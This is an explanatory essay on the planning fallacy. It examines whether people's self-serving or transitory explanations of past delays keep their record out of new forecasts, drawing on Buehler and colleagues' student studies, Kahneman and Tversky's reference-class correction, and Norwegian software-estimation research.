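# Explaining away past delays: self-serving attributions in the planning fallacy

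## How explaining away a delay keeps it out of the next forecast

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied it in university students who had theses, essays and household chores to finish. One of several reasons they proposed for it concerns attributions, which are people's explanations of what caused an event. They suggested that planners attribute their earlier delays to one-off causes, and so see no reason to allow more time in the new plan.

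In a classroom survey, students told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished 68% of their past projects later than they expected. For Study 1, the researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo and asked each for a realistic submission date. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates. The 33 students who submitted before the records stopped two semesters later had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% of the full 37 finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers didn't ask the thesis writers about their earlier projects, so the evidence that students know about their past delays comes from the survey. In a later study in the series, they asked the same people about both their past projects and their predictions.

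The optimistic bias is the average amount by which predictions fall short of outcomes, here 21.6 days. The absolute error is the average size of the miss, whether early or late. In Study 1 it was nearly the same, 22.6 days, because hardly anyone finished much ahead of their estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, which reduced the bias to 6.9 days. The absolute error barely changed, at 23.2 days, because some students now finished earlier than predicted while others still finished later. Fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

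### The inside view and three obstacles to leaving it

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced the planning fallacy to the kind of information planners use. They can use information about the case at hand, such as the chapters left to write or the hours free on Tuesday, or information about how similar cases turned out. Forecasting from the first kind is what Kahneman later called the inside view, and forecasting from the second is the outside view. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from.

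Forecasts made from the inside view tend to be too short. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Kahneman and Tversky point out that each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people judge that combined chance poorly. Adding slack seldom helps enough, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original. Wishful thinking may also play a part, although Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

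Knowing the record does not by itself lead anyone to take the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members privately estimated that they would finish a draft in one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate minutes earlier, yet that estimate was in line with everyone else's. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke and bases the case for the outside view on more general grounds.

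Buehler and colleagues name three obstacles that could produce this. The first is that people think about the future when they predict. Someone asked when a job will be done starts to imagine doing it, and that story doesn't naturally include last year's job.

The second obstacle is that "similar" is hard to define. Past projects differ from the new one in many ways, and the planner has to decide which differences matter, because the plan doesn't settle it. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes an example from a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, in which a manager planning an olefin plant with a new processing technology would naturally look at existing olefin plants, but might learn more from other chemical plants that had used a new process.

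The third obstacle is attribution. The planner recalls a similar project that ran late but explains the delay in a way that makes it seem irrelevant to the new forecast. Discounting the past in this way differs from forgetting to consider it. A question was enough to make Fox think of the other teams, but a reminder may do little for a planner who has already considered the record and explained it away. Buehler and colleagues tested this possibility by making students connect their past record to the forecast.

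### What an explanation does to a forecast

Their example is an academic who takes home a briefcase full of work every Friday and never finishes it. The academic blames visits from the in-laws. This weekend the in-laws are away, so finishing all of it looks feasible.

Psychologists rate such a cause on three dimensions. It may be external (it lies outside the person) or internal. It may be transitory, which some authors call unstable, or it may be stable and last. And it may be specific, affecting only this kind of task, or global. Buehler and colleagues argue that people need not carry a past result forward when they see its cause as external, transitory and specific, and they had students' explanations for late work rated on all three. The in-laws fit the description completely. Other explanations for the same briefcase fit it only in part:

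| Explanation | Locus | Duration | Reach | Forecast for next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My in-laws were visiting" | external | transitory | specific | They are away, so the work will get done |
| "I was lazy that week" | internal | transitory | global | That week is over, so the work will get done |
| "I tend to procrastinate" | internal | stable | global | Expect the same again, here and elsewhere |
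| "The library shuts at weekends" | external | stable | specific | Expect the same again, though not on weekdays |

Whether a delay carries over to the next attempt at the same task depends mainly on how long its cause lasts. The first two rows lead to the same forecast despite differing in locus, and the first and last lead to opposite forecasts despite sharing one. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, likewise concluded that people's expectations in general after a success or failure depend on whether they think the cause will persist, not on whether it lies inside or outside them. Mood, fatigue and a temporary lapse of effort, for example, are internal causes that don't last.

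Weiner lists twelve studies that support this principle. Half measured people's own explanations, and the other half gave people explanations. Weiner says none of the studies is definitive, though their findings agree closely. They cover exam marks, puzzles, sales and job performance rather than completion dates, so applying the principle to planning requires a small further inference. The wording of an explanation can also mislead, because "lazy" may describe a bad week or a lasting trait, and people lengthen their next forecast only if they mean the trait.

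The third dimension, reach, differs from the other two because a specific cause lets the planner dismiss a delay only when the new task counts as a different kind of task. Someone whose grant applications always stall in the finance office can still expect to finish a book review on time, but the same cause applies in full to the next grant application. The evidence for this dimension is also weaker. Although the distinction between specific and global causes seems sensible, none of the studies Weiner reviewed on how people sort causes had found it.

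The locus of a cause (whether it lies inside or outside the person) matters more for blame than for forecasting. A self-serving attribution explains a person's failure in a way that spares them, compared with how they explain their successes or other people's failures. Blaming the in-laws for a briefcase of unfinished work spares the academic. Saying "I was lazy that week" doesn't, but it also keeps the unfinished work out of the next forecast. Blaming the library is as comfortable as blaming the in-laws, but an academic who does so should still expect trouble next weekend. Protecting self-esteem is therefore separate from ignoring one's record, even if one explanation often does both.

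### Ten unlikely mishaps

A true explanation of a past delay can still make the next forecast less accurate. Suppose a project is planned to take 20 weeks, but ten independent mishaps could delay it, such as a supplier failing, a colleague falling ill or a permit getting lost. Each has a 10% chance of happening and would add 3 weeks. The chance that none happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average one mishap happens, so the expected duration is 20 + 10 × 0.1 × 3 = 23 weeks.

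Now suppose the planner has run several such projects and about two-thirds of them came in late. One lost three weeks to the supplier, another to the illness, and another to the permit. The planner correctly judges that each cause was a fluke, with a 90% chance of not happening next time, and so disregards all the delays and forecasts 20 weeks.

A planner who thinks "this cause will not recur" is probably right, but it doesn't follow that "no such delay will recur". Any of the ten mishaps could cause a delay, and at least one occurs about 65% of the time. Even if the planner had learnt from experience and eliminated two of the causes for good, the chance of no delay would rise only to 43%, and the expected duration would be 22.4 weeks.

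Dismissing a delay is sometimes right, though. If the same cause delayed every past project and that cause is gone, 20 weeks is a sound forecast. An academic who lost every weekend to visits from in-laws may reasonably expect to do better now that they have moved abroad. A record of many delays with a different excuse for each is a warning sign, because it shows how many ways there are to be late, even though the variety also makes each delay look like a special case.

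### The five-step correction and where discounting defeats it

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for bringing past outcomes back into a forecast. They wrote it for an expert working with an analyst, and illustrated it with a publisher forecasting a book's sales.

1. Choose a reference class for which the outcomes are known or can be estimated.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, at least its average and its spread. For completion times, MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, gives the example of a student who has mostly finished assignments two days before the deadline.
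3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case at hand.
4. Judge how well this sort of information predicts outcomes, as a correlation r between predictions and results, with 0 for no predictive value and 1 for perfect prediction.
5. Pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average, by more when r is low.

The last step is a formula:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

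In their example the publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that into a rough value for r by doubling the proportion and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. (The 2003 restatement that Collins quotes attaches r to the wrong term, so that a worthless prediction would receive no correction at all. The 1970s version is the one to use.)

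For the invented project, the class average is 23 weeks and the intuitive estimate is 20. With r = 0.4, the corrected forecast is 23 + 0.4 × (20 − 23) = 21.8 weeks. Using r = 0.4 assumes the planner knows something about this project that sets it apart from the others. If 20 weeks is just the mishap-free schedule that every project in the class started with, r is zero and the forecast should be 23 weeks.

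Using a correlation for r can mislead anyone forecasting time, because a correlation measures whether people get the order right, and they can do that while all being too optimistic. The thesis writers' predictions correlated at 0.77 with the outcomes but were too optimistic. With their true average of 55.5 days, their average prediction of 33.9 days and that correlation, the formula gives 38.9 days, still more than two weeks short. Another suggestion from Kahneman and Tversky avoids this problem. They advise asking by what percentage a project will overrun its budget, because unlike projects are easier to compare in those terms and the question brings past overruns to mind. Applied to time, the question would have made the thesis writers consider an average overrun of about 64%.

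Discounting can defeat the procedure at step one, when the planner chooses the reference class. The planner drops the project with the failed supplier because this project has a better supplier, then drops the one with the illness because everyone is well. If the planner drops only the late projects, the rest average 20 weeks, the same as the intuitive estimate, and the formula returns 20 whatever the value of r. If the planner drops every project, there is no class average and the planner has only the intuitive estimate.

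Explaining away a delay can also distort step four. The planner keeps the old projects but counts their forecasts as accurate, reasoning that the plan would have held but for the permit. If every past forecast counts as accurate, r rises to 1 and the formula again returns 20 weeks. Kahneman and Tversky warn that hindsight leads experts to overrate how predictable outcomes were, and they recommend computing r from recorded predictions and results wherever such records exist. Recorded dates make it harder to count a missed forecast as accurate.

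Step one, choosing the class, has no equally firm safeguard. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off between having enough cases and having comparable ones, and they stress that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. The ten mishaps do imply that the class should be chosen by what the planner knew when each project began. Team size and the novelty of the work meet that requirement, but the lost permit doesn't, because at the start of that project it was one of ten unlikely events, as it is at the start of the next.

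## What people say about why their own work ran late

In two of five studies published in 1994, Buehler and colleagues asked students why their past work had run late. In one of these, Study 3, they also recorded what students thought about while making a forecast, and past delays hardly came up.

### Thinking aloud

Seventy-eight psychology students each filled out a questionnaire alone and were told to say every thought that came to mind while a tape recorder ran. They described a school project they planned to finish within two weeks, gave its deadline and predicted when they would finish. On average they were 83.5% certain of finishing by their predicted date, but only 43.6% did. The 70 students who had finished by the time of a follow-up call had expected to need 6.0 days and reported taking 7.1.

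The audible recordings, from 67 students, contained 247 separate thoughts, fewer than four per student. Two research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses sorted the thoughts into categories. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans, such as using a parent's computer to type the work up. Another 15% were about the deadline, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. Only 7% were about the student's own past projects, and nearly all of those were successes, with past problems making up 1%.

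The students rarely mentioned the past, but they may still have considered it when making their predictions. They didn't talk much about their deadlines either, yet their predictions followed the deadlines closely, with a correlation of 0.87, so something can evidently shape a forecast without being said aloud. Buehler and colleagues doubt that the recordings captured all of the students' thinking. The researchers had also expected students who drew on the past to predict more realistically. Students who finished on time did devote more of their thoughts to past projects (12%, against 5% for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and there were too few mentions of the past to test the idea properly.

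The recordings suggest that people seldom explain away a delay out loud while forecasting. The researchers had to ask for explanations, and did so after the students had made their predictions.

### How the explanations scored

Each student recalled a time they had finished a similar project later than they expected, and explained why. For comparison, they did the same for a friend's late project. Sixty students gave usable answers. Most of the other answers were inaudible, but eight students said they couldn't recall ever having finished later than they expected. Four research assistants rated each explanation on the three dimensions of a cause, using 7-point scales with higher scores meaning more external, more transitory or more specific.

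In Study 4 the researchers chose the task, giving 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. At a second session the students said whether they had finished by the time they had predicted, explained why, and rated their explanation on the same three dimensions. The researchers had asked some of them to recall past assignments before predicting, but this made no significant difference to how they explained the outcome.

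| Average rating | External | Transitory | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3: own late project | 3.40 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Study 3: friend's late project | 2.92 | 3.81 | 3.61 |
| Study 4: students who finished late | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Study 4: students who finished on time | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

(For Study 3, Buehler and colleagues print the friend's average first in each pair, so the figures are easy to read the wrong way round.)

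Studies 3 and 4 had similar results, even though outsiders rated the causes in Study 3 and the students did so themselves in Study 4. People saw the causes of their own lateness as more transitory and more specific than the causes of a friend's lateness or of finishing on time. All four differences are statistically significant, and the differences in transitoriness are larger.

On the 7-point scale of how external a cause was, where the midpoint is 4, students' explanations of their own lateness averaged 3.40 and 3.5 in the two studies, so they attributed their delays somewhat more to themselves than to other people or circumstances. In the first of these studies, they rated the causes of their own delays as slightly more external than the causes of a friend's, but a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if there were no real difference, which misses the usual 5% cut-off.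 The gap in Study 4 was smaller and also not significant. In their abstract, Buehler and colleagues nevertheless describe the causes in both studies as "relatively external, transient, and specific".

Scribbr's *What Is the Planning Fallacy?*, an explainer for students, goes further and claims that people blame circumstances for their late projects but tend to feel solely responsible for their successes. The ratings don't support this. Students who finished on time rated their reasons as only 0.3 points less external than late finishers did. A better summary is that people see the causes of their own delays as temporary and specific to the task, whoever was at fault. Roger Buehler's later summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology is close to this. Buehler writes that people feel their earlier experiences are not relevant to the new task, and doesn't mention blame.

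The correction does not weaken the theory, because the ratings differ most on duration, the dimension that matters most for a forecast.

### Could the explanations simply be accurate?

Buehler and colleagues point out that the students may have been right about what caused their delays. In Study 3 the students chose which delays to recall, so they may have passed over their ordinary late essays and picked one that a burst pipe or a bout of flu really had held up. The raters would then be correct to score the cause as transitory and specific.

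Researchers could deal with this by recruiting pairs of friends, picking one late project for each from dated records, and asking both friends to explain both projects. The person who was late and the friend would then be explaining the same delay, so the choice of delay couldn't produce the difference between their explanations. Both would need to see the same account of events first, because the friend would probably know less about what had happened. Including projects that finished on time would also help. Without them, as Buehler and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell whether the students were excusing lateness or whether they attribute everything they do to more temporary causes than they cite for their friends.

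In Study 4 everyone explained the same assignment, but students were not randomly assigned to finish late or on time. Those with settled lives may finish on time and correctly credit stable causes, while those with less settled lives may finish late and correctly name temporary ones. One remedy is to follow the same students through a dozen assignments and compare how each student explains the late ones and the punctual ones. Another is to make lateness partly random, for instance by giving a randomly chosen half of the students a tutorial that takes three times as long as it appears to, so that the two groups are alike in how settled their lives are.

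Comparing each student with themselves would still leave one innocent explanation, which the ten mishaps illustrate. If work finishes on time unless something goes wrong, an honest planner will attribute every late project to what went wrong and every punctual one to ordinary routine. The reasons for lateness will then look more transitory without any self-deception. To tell bias from accurate reporting, researchers would have to check whether the causes people call transitory recur. Neither 1994 study did this, so the ratings show how people describe their delays but not whether those descriptions are wrong.

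### Students in Canada and Japan

If planners needed self-serving explanations to be optimistic, people who don't explain their delays that way should make better forecasts. *The Planning Fallacy*, a 2010 review by Buehler, Griffin and Peetz, describes a 2003 study by Buehler and other colleagues that offers a rough test. Canadian students gave self-serving explanations, while Japanese students showed the reverse pattern.

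The Japanese and Canadian students were too optimistic by about the same amount. They predicted that they would finish about two days before the deadline, recalled that they typically finished one day before, and actually finished about half a day before. Their forecasts were therefore about a day and a half too early, and repeating what they remembered would have cut the error to about half a day. The Japanese students left their record out of the forecast just as the Canadians did, even though they didn't explain away their past delays in the way that should make the record more comfortable to ignore.

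Comparing two countries can't establish how much explanations matter within either one. The Japanese students may have been absorbed in their plans, like the students on the tapes. They may also have blamed themselves for their delays but cited temporary causes, like the academic who admits to a lazy week. But people can evidently be this optimistic without excusing themselves for past delays.

The Canadian half of this study comes closest to repeating the 1994 result. No direct replication of either 1994 comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the finding still depends mainly on data from 60 psychology students in one study and about 120 in the other.

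In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Planning Fallacy put into Context*, Morrissey (2019) tested whether a sense of control makes people underestimate how long a task will take. Participants gave shorter estimates for a future task after doing a task they could control than after one they couldn't, but how much control they felt they had was unrelated to their estimates. Feeling in control of a task is different from explaining a past delay, but this result doesn't support the idea that locus drives the forecast.

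In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a thesis that Buehler supervised, Friesdorf (2020) asked 322 people in two studies how much earlier or later than predicted they had finished past projects. On average they said slightly later, and being aware of this didn't make their predictions for a current project any less optimistic. That fits the planning fallacy well, but it doesn't show whether people's explanations for past delays kept them from using their record when they made new predictions.

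### Explanations at work

Professionals have more at stake than students when they explain late work to a researcher, because they have reputations and clients to protect. They also have more past projects to learn from. Buehler, Griffin and Peetz report interviews with a dozen software engineers, who agreed that their past projects had run late and that those projects couldn't inform the forecast for a new one. The engineers were clearly discounting the past, but this doesn't show how they explained the delays. An engineer might dismiss an old project because the cause of its delay no longer exists, or just because the new project uses a different technology.

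In *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error* (2004), Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold examined how people at a Norwegian company explained the accuracy of their estimates. The company had about 100 employees and built web portals and online shops. The estimates were of working hours, not finishing dates. One of the researchers interviewed eight managers, and another 29 employees filled in reports on 68 mostly small projects, giving reasons for the accuracy or inaccuracy of each estimate.

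The reasons varied with the person's job. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Understanding Reasons for Errors in Software Effort Estimates*, an earlier version of the paper, list what each interviewee said:

- The manager of the graphic designers said that project managers weren't skilled at planning work that mixed several disciplines.
- A project manager with a technical background said that clients couldn't deliver a good specification, which led to unplanned rework.
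- A project manager with a background in interface design said that projects brought interface designers in too late.
- The most senior project manager said that the company paid too little attention to the project manager's role, and so gave too little training and feedback.

People tended not to criticize the work of their own role, though there were exceptions. The technical project manager also mentioned that too little time was spent on estimating and planning, which is at least partly a project manager's job.

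Most of these causes are external, and most are lasting. A company that gives its staff no systematic feedback this year will probably give them none next year. Someone who believes such an explanation should add hours to the next estimate, like the academic whose library shuts at weekends. The interviewees blamed others, but this gave them no reason to disregard their past delays.

Each project report, by contrast, concerned a single piece of work. Jørgensen and Moløkken counted 22 of the 68 reports in which employees gave unexpected events or overlooked tasks as a reason for an inaccurate estimate, and 15 in which they gave client change requests or features added along the way. In only one did they mention putting too little effort into the estimate itself. When an estimate was accurate, employees often credited their own foresight or knowledge. Ten mentioned a large buffer and nine experience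 from a similar project, though another ten said the project had been simple.

This looks much more like blaming circumstances than anything in the student ratings, but nobody rated these explanations on scales. The researchers judged for themselves what lay within a person's control, and they counted overlooked tasks as mostly outside it, although an overlooked task could as easily be the estimator's mistake. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold also note that people may describe the same problem differently. A project manager may call it "change requests", while someone else calls it poor control of change requests, which is the project manager's responsibility. In their view, people in different roles differed more in how they worded the causes than in which causes they had in mind.

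People also leave out some causes. Few of the reports mention pressure to lower an estimate so that a project could go ahead. Yet the researchers gathered from lunchtime conversations with developers that clients' unrealistic hopes of a low price may have contributed to many of the overruns. This pressure would have been a convenient outside cause to name, but anyone who named it would have had to admit giving in to it.

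The reports also provide a real counterpart to the ten mishaps. Unexpected events, overlooked tasks and changes in what the client wanted appear in 36 of the 68 reports, and the estimates for those projects fell short by about 30% of the work they eventually took. An employee could truthfully write that nobody had seen a particular change coming, while the company could have predicted that about half its projects would suffer something of the kind. (The company was not especially optimistic overall. Because other projects took less work than estimated, the average shortfall across all 68 was only 8%, although the average miss in either direction was 28%.)

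All eight interviewees spoke as if a cause simply produces an overrun, and none said that it makes one more likely. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold suspect that this hinders learning. An estimator who believes that bad specifications simply produce overruns can disregard past overruns when given a good specification, without allowing for everything else that can go wrong.

Before each project, the employees had also said how accurate their estimates of similar work usually were. Those who put their typical error at 20% or more went on to underestimate by more than their colleagues. The difference was about 23% of the work the projects took, after allowing for whether a developer or a project manager had made the estimate. This group had only about 16 projects, and the statistical model accounts for little of the variation between projects. These employees may just have been poor estimators,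 but they knew their estimates tended to be well off and still didn't allow enough for it.

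## Whether these explanations cause the optimism

If planners are too optimistic because they explain away past delays, changing how they explain those delays should change their forecasts. The most direct test would be to take planners who had all finished the same project late, lead half to see the cause as temporary and half to see it as lasting, and compare their next predictions. In Study 4, Buehler and colleagues tested this less directly. They made some students treat their past as relevant to the forecast, but did not try to change how the students explained past delays.

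### Making the past relevant

A control group predicted when they would finish the one-hour computer tutorial. A second group first estimated what share of their earlier short assignments they had finished four days before the deadline, three days before, and so on, and then said how early they typically finished. They then made the same prediction, with instructions to keep these experiences in mind.

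A third group answered the same questions, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they left their usual margin before the deadline. They also wrote a plausible story, based on their past experience, of how they might finish it at that time. They then predicted when they would actually finish. The computer recorded when each student finished, without their knowing.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, early or late | Finished by predicted time |
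|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled and wrote the story | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

People can evidently remember their record without using it in a forecast. Students who had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline were as optimistic as students who hadn't yet been asked. Those who had to connect the past to the tutorial predicted finishing about a day and a half later, and their optimistic bias disappeared. The three groups' actual completion times did not differ significantly, so the exercise changed students' forecasts rather than when they finished.

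It is less clear that attributions are why people leave their past record out of their predictions. The students recalled how close to their deadlines they had finished, not how often they had missed their own predictions. Someone who always hands work in a day early has nothing to excuse, and may doubt that old essays have much to do with a one-hour tutorial. The researchers also never asked the students to explain those earlier assignments, only the tutorial after it was over.

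Writing the story may have been enough by itself to make the students predict later finishes. Buehler and colleagues had no group that imagined a slow finish without reference to the past, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out. In later experiments, people largely disregarded pessimistic scenarios when predicting their own completion times, but not when predicting someone else's. This makes the story alone a less likely explanation, but the students had also just worked out a late date, which could have pulled their predictions later.

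The students in the third group did not simply base their predictions on their own record either. Those who usually finished later did not predict noticeably later dates, and only five of the 40 mentioned the past when writing down their thoughts, the same number as in the group that only recalled it. The researchers suggest that the exercise may have persuaded students that something unforeseen would probably come up, or just led them to add a safety margin.

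The exercise didn't make the forecasts more accurate, either. The average error stayed at about two days, because students now predicted too late about as often as too early. Predictions based on their past record would have been even less accurate. Deadlines averaged about ten and a half days, so a typical margin of 1.3 days would have meant finishing around day nine, but the students actually finished before day seven. They were right to expect to finish earlier than usual, but most overestimated how much earlier.

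### Wanting to finish early

Planners may have a motive to discount their record. In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions* (1997), Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald compared taxpayers who expected a refund with those who didn't. Those expecting a refund predicted filing dates about 10 days earlier than the others predicted, but filed only about 3 days earlier. People who are owed money may differ from other taxpayers in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the refund caused the extra optimism. The researchers therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which they paid some people for speed. The payment led those people to consider their past performance less relevant.

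In Experiment 2 of MacDonald's thesis, 120 students did two timed rounds of a word puzzle and predicted how long a third would take. Half could win two dollars by beating their earlier time by one minute, or four dollars by beating it by two. After the third round, all the students wrote down what they had been thinking when they made their predictions. The students offered money devoted 29.4% of their reported thoughts to explaining why their past times didn't apply, compared with 12.6% for the others.

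Some of that discounting was justified, because the money also made people faster. Among the students who knew their earlier times, those paid for speed predicted 4.95 minutes and took 5.48, while the others predicted 7.69 and took 7.27. Part of this gap existed before anyone mentioned money, since the students paid for speed happened to have done the earlier rounds faster. They had averaged about 6.5 minutes in those rounds, and they expected to improve by 1.5 minutes but improved by 1.0. Their predictions were half a minute too optimistic on average, but would have been a minute too pessimistic if they had ignored the incentive and predicted their old average.

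MacDonald also counted more than excuses for failure as discounting. One example is a student who expects to be quicker because "I think I have the hang of it now", which is a claim about practice and may well be true. The students reported these thoughts after finishing the third round, so some may have been explaining the result they had just got. In Experiment 1, 60 students thought aloud while they predicted, and offering a prize for speed affected neither their thoughts nor their forecasts. But the prize also didn't make them noticeably keener to finish quickly, so the experiment was a weak test.

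The payment results show that wanting to finish early can increase both discounting and optimism, but not that the discounting produces the optimism. A student who wants the four dollars may choose an optimistic estimate first and find reasons for it afterwards.

### Forecasting for someone else

An outsider has no stake in the work finishing early and no past delays of their own to excuse. In Study 5, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when people in the control group of Study 4 would finish the tutorial. Each observer learned one person's deadline and that person's own prediction. Some also read the person's thoughts and plans, some the person's account of how early they usually finished, and some both.

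The people doing the work predicted an average of 5.5 days and took 6.8, while observers predicted 8.5. In their written thoughts, 48% of observers mentioned the past, compared with 2.4% of the people they were predicting for. This fits the idea that people are more willing to use someone else's record than their own. But the observers were no more accurate. Their predictions were too long by an average of 1.7 days, and their average error in either direction was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people doing the work, a difference that could be due to chance.

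Using the record also explains little of the gap between the two sets of predictions. Observers who saw only the person's thoughts and plans, and who rarely mentioned the past, still predicted 8.0 days on average. Adding the person's record raised the average to between 8.7 and 8.8 days. So about two and a half of the three days' difference appeared when observers had no record to use or discount.

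Outsiders were cautious for some other reason. Among those who saw only the plans, 59% wrote about things that might go wrong, compared with 10% of the people making the plans. Outsiders also responded more to the length of the deadline. They lack the planners' motive, but they also lack a detailed picture of the coming week and don't know what held up the earlier work. Study 5 can't separate the effects of these differences.

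### Remembering the past as shorter than it was

The main rival explanation is that planners do use the past but remember it wrongly. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) set it out in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*. Suppose an essay took five hours but its writer remembers four. A forecast of four hours for the next essay would be too short, even though the writer relied entirely on experience and made no excuses. In support, Roy and colleagues pointed out that errors in remembered and predicted durations tend to go in the same direction.

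Griffin and Buehler replied the same year, in *Biases and Fallacies, Memories and Predictions*, that this doesn't explain the planning fallacy, since planners already know that similar work ran late. Study 4 supports them, because its students finished the tutorial well before their remembered habits implied. If they misremembered their past, they remembered it as worse than it was. Faulty memory could still contribute in other cases. The Canadian and Japanese students described above remembered finishing past work half a day earlier than they went on to finish, which could account for about a third of their bias.

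The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when planners see accurate records of how long past tasks took. If bad memory is the only problem, the records should improve planners' forecasts, but planners who explain away the past should find a reason why the records don't apply and predict much as before. A simpler possibility is that planners don't think about the past at all.

| Why the forecast is too short | If the planner recalls the past | If the planner sees accurate times |
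|---|---|---|
| The past doesn't come to mind | It gets longer | It gets longer |
| The planner explains the past away | Little change | Little change, unless something forces a connection |
| The planner remembers the past as too short | It stays too short | It gets longer and more accurate |

Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld ran this test in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (2008). In two experiments, students who were about to count sheets of paper or write an essay learned how long a similar task had taken them. In a third, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long other people had taken. Accurate times improved predictions in all three experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely explain away their record, but it is about equally consistent with people forgetting to consider the past and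 with people misremembering it.

The tasks in these experiments were short, and participants had little to gain from an optimistic estimate. One stack of paper is also much like another, so it is hard to dismiss an earlier attempt as irrelevant. The experiments looked only at how long a task takes once someone is working on it. A finishing date also depends on what else the person has to do that week, which gives them far more ways to explain away a delay.

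MacDonald had in effect already combined accurate records with a motive. Fifteen students learned their earlier times but weren't paid for speed. They had averaged 7.3 minutes, predicted 6.7 and took 7.0, so their predictions stayed fairly close to their record. Students who knew their times and were paid for speed made predictions much further from theirs. The groups are small, but the results suggest that people tend to use accurate times until they have a reason to want a different answer. Memory errors also look too small to explain all the optimism in that experiment. Students who didn't know their times and weren't paid for speed predicted about a minute less than they had been taking, but they later underestimated their earlier times by only about 16 seconds.

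### Software developers who reviewed their own estimates

In a review after a project, people look at accurate records and are invited to explain them. Jørgensen and Gruschke (2009), in *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments*, tested whether such reviews help. They hired 20 software professionals in Norway at close to their normal fees and had each one estimate and complete the same five changes to a small web system. None knew that others were doing the same work.

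Ten of the developers, chosen by coin toss, held a review after each task. They saw their estimate, the hours they had actually spent and their average error so far. They then spent about 30 minutes writing down the reasons for the error, what they had learned and how it should affect their next estimate. The other ten went on to the next task without a review.

The reviews made no difference to accuracy. Over the last four tasks, the median error was 50% of the actual hours in the review group and 49% in the group without reviews. Both groups improved as they went along, so a company that had held reviews without a comparison group could easily have credited the reviews. The developers had taken the exercise seriously, writing about 1,000 words each. They admitted to spending too little time on estimates and making design errors, and they also mentioned unexpected problems and unclear specifications.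 They drew sensible lessons, such as allowing more time for testing.

This is only a partial test of discounting. In both groups the typical estimate on those tasks was neither too high nor too low, so there was no general optimism for the reviews to reduce. With ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Jørgensen and Gruschke suggest that the other developers may have learned just as much by doing the work, and that some of those who held reviews overreacted to their latest mistake. The review group's errors did vary more from task to task, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

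The developers' confidence shows the discounting more clearly. Before each task, they gave the probability that the actual hours would fall within 10% of their estimate. One developer put this at about 50% for each of the first three tasks, then learned that all three had fallen outside the range. Developers in this position typically lowered their confidence slightly or not at all, and instead wrote about how to estimate better next time. They treated the misses as a fault they were about to fix, so they saw no reason to expect more.

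In a follow-up, 83 other software professionals each received the record of one of the 20 developers and judged how likely that developer's next estimates were to be right. On the fourth task, the developers' average confidence that their estimates would be accurate to within 10% was about 1.8 times the proportion that were. The outsiders' confidence was about 0.9 times that proportion. On the fifth task, the ratios were about 2.8 for the developers and 1.7 for the outsiders, so the outsiders were also overconfident, but less than the developers.

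Jørgensen and Gruschke conclude that the problem comes more from misjudging one's own performance than from misunderstanding probability. That seems reasonable, since people with similar backgrounds did better when using someone else's record of the same kind. But the comparison is between two separate experiments, and the outsiders had neither made the estimates nor written the code. As in Study 5, they lacked the planner's motive and much of the planner's knowledge.

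### What to ask after a project

Reviewing only why a project ran late makes it easy for a team to discount the delay, because they can decide that each cause has gone or that they know how to prevent it. Asking people to remember their record before they forecast doesn't prevent this either, as the second group in Study 4 showed.

In the procedure that did remove the bias, participants had to give a date. A project team using it would work out when the new work will finish if it overruns by as much as earlier projects did, then write down how that could happen, and only then make a forecast. The dates of earlier projects should come from records, because the students in Study 4 would have been far too pessimistic if they had relied on their memories. Even then, the team should expect its forecasts to be less optimistic on average, but should not expect any single forecast to be closer to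 the actual finish date.

Another option is to give the record to someone outside the project, which suits judgements of confidence particularly well. Outsiders may, however, predict finishing dates that are too late. In Study 5, the midpoint between the average predictions of planners and observers was 7.0 days, very close to the actual 6.8, but one tutorial is not enough evidence to recommend averaging the two.

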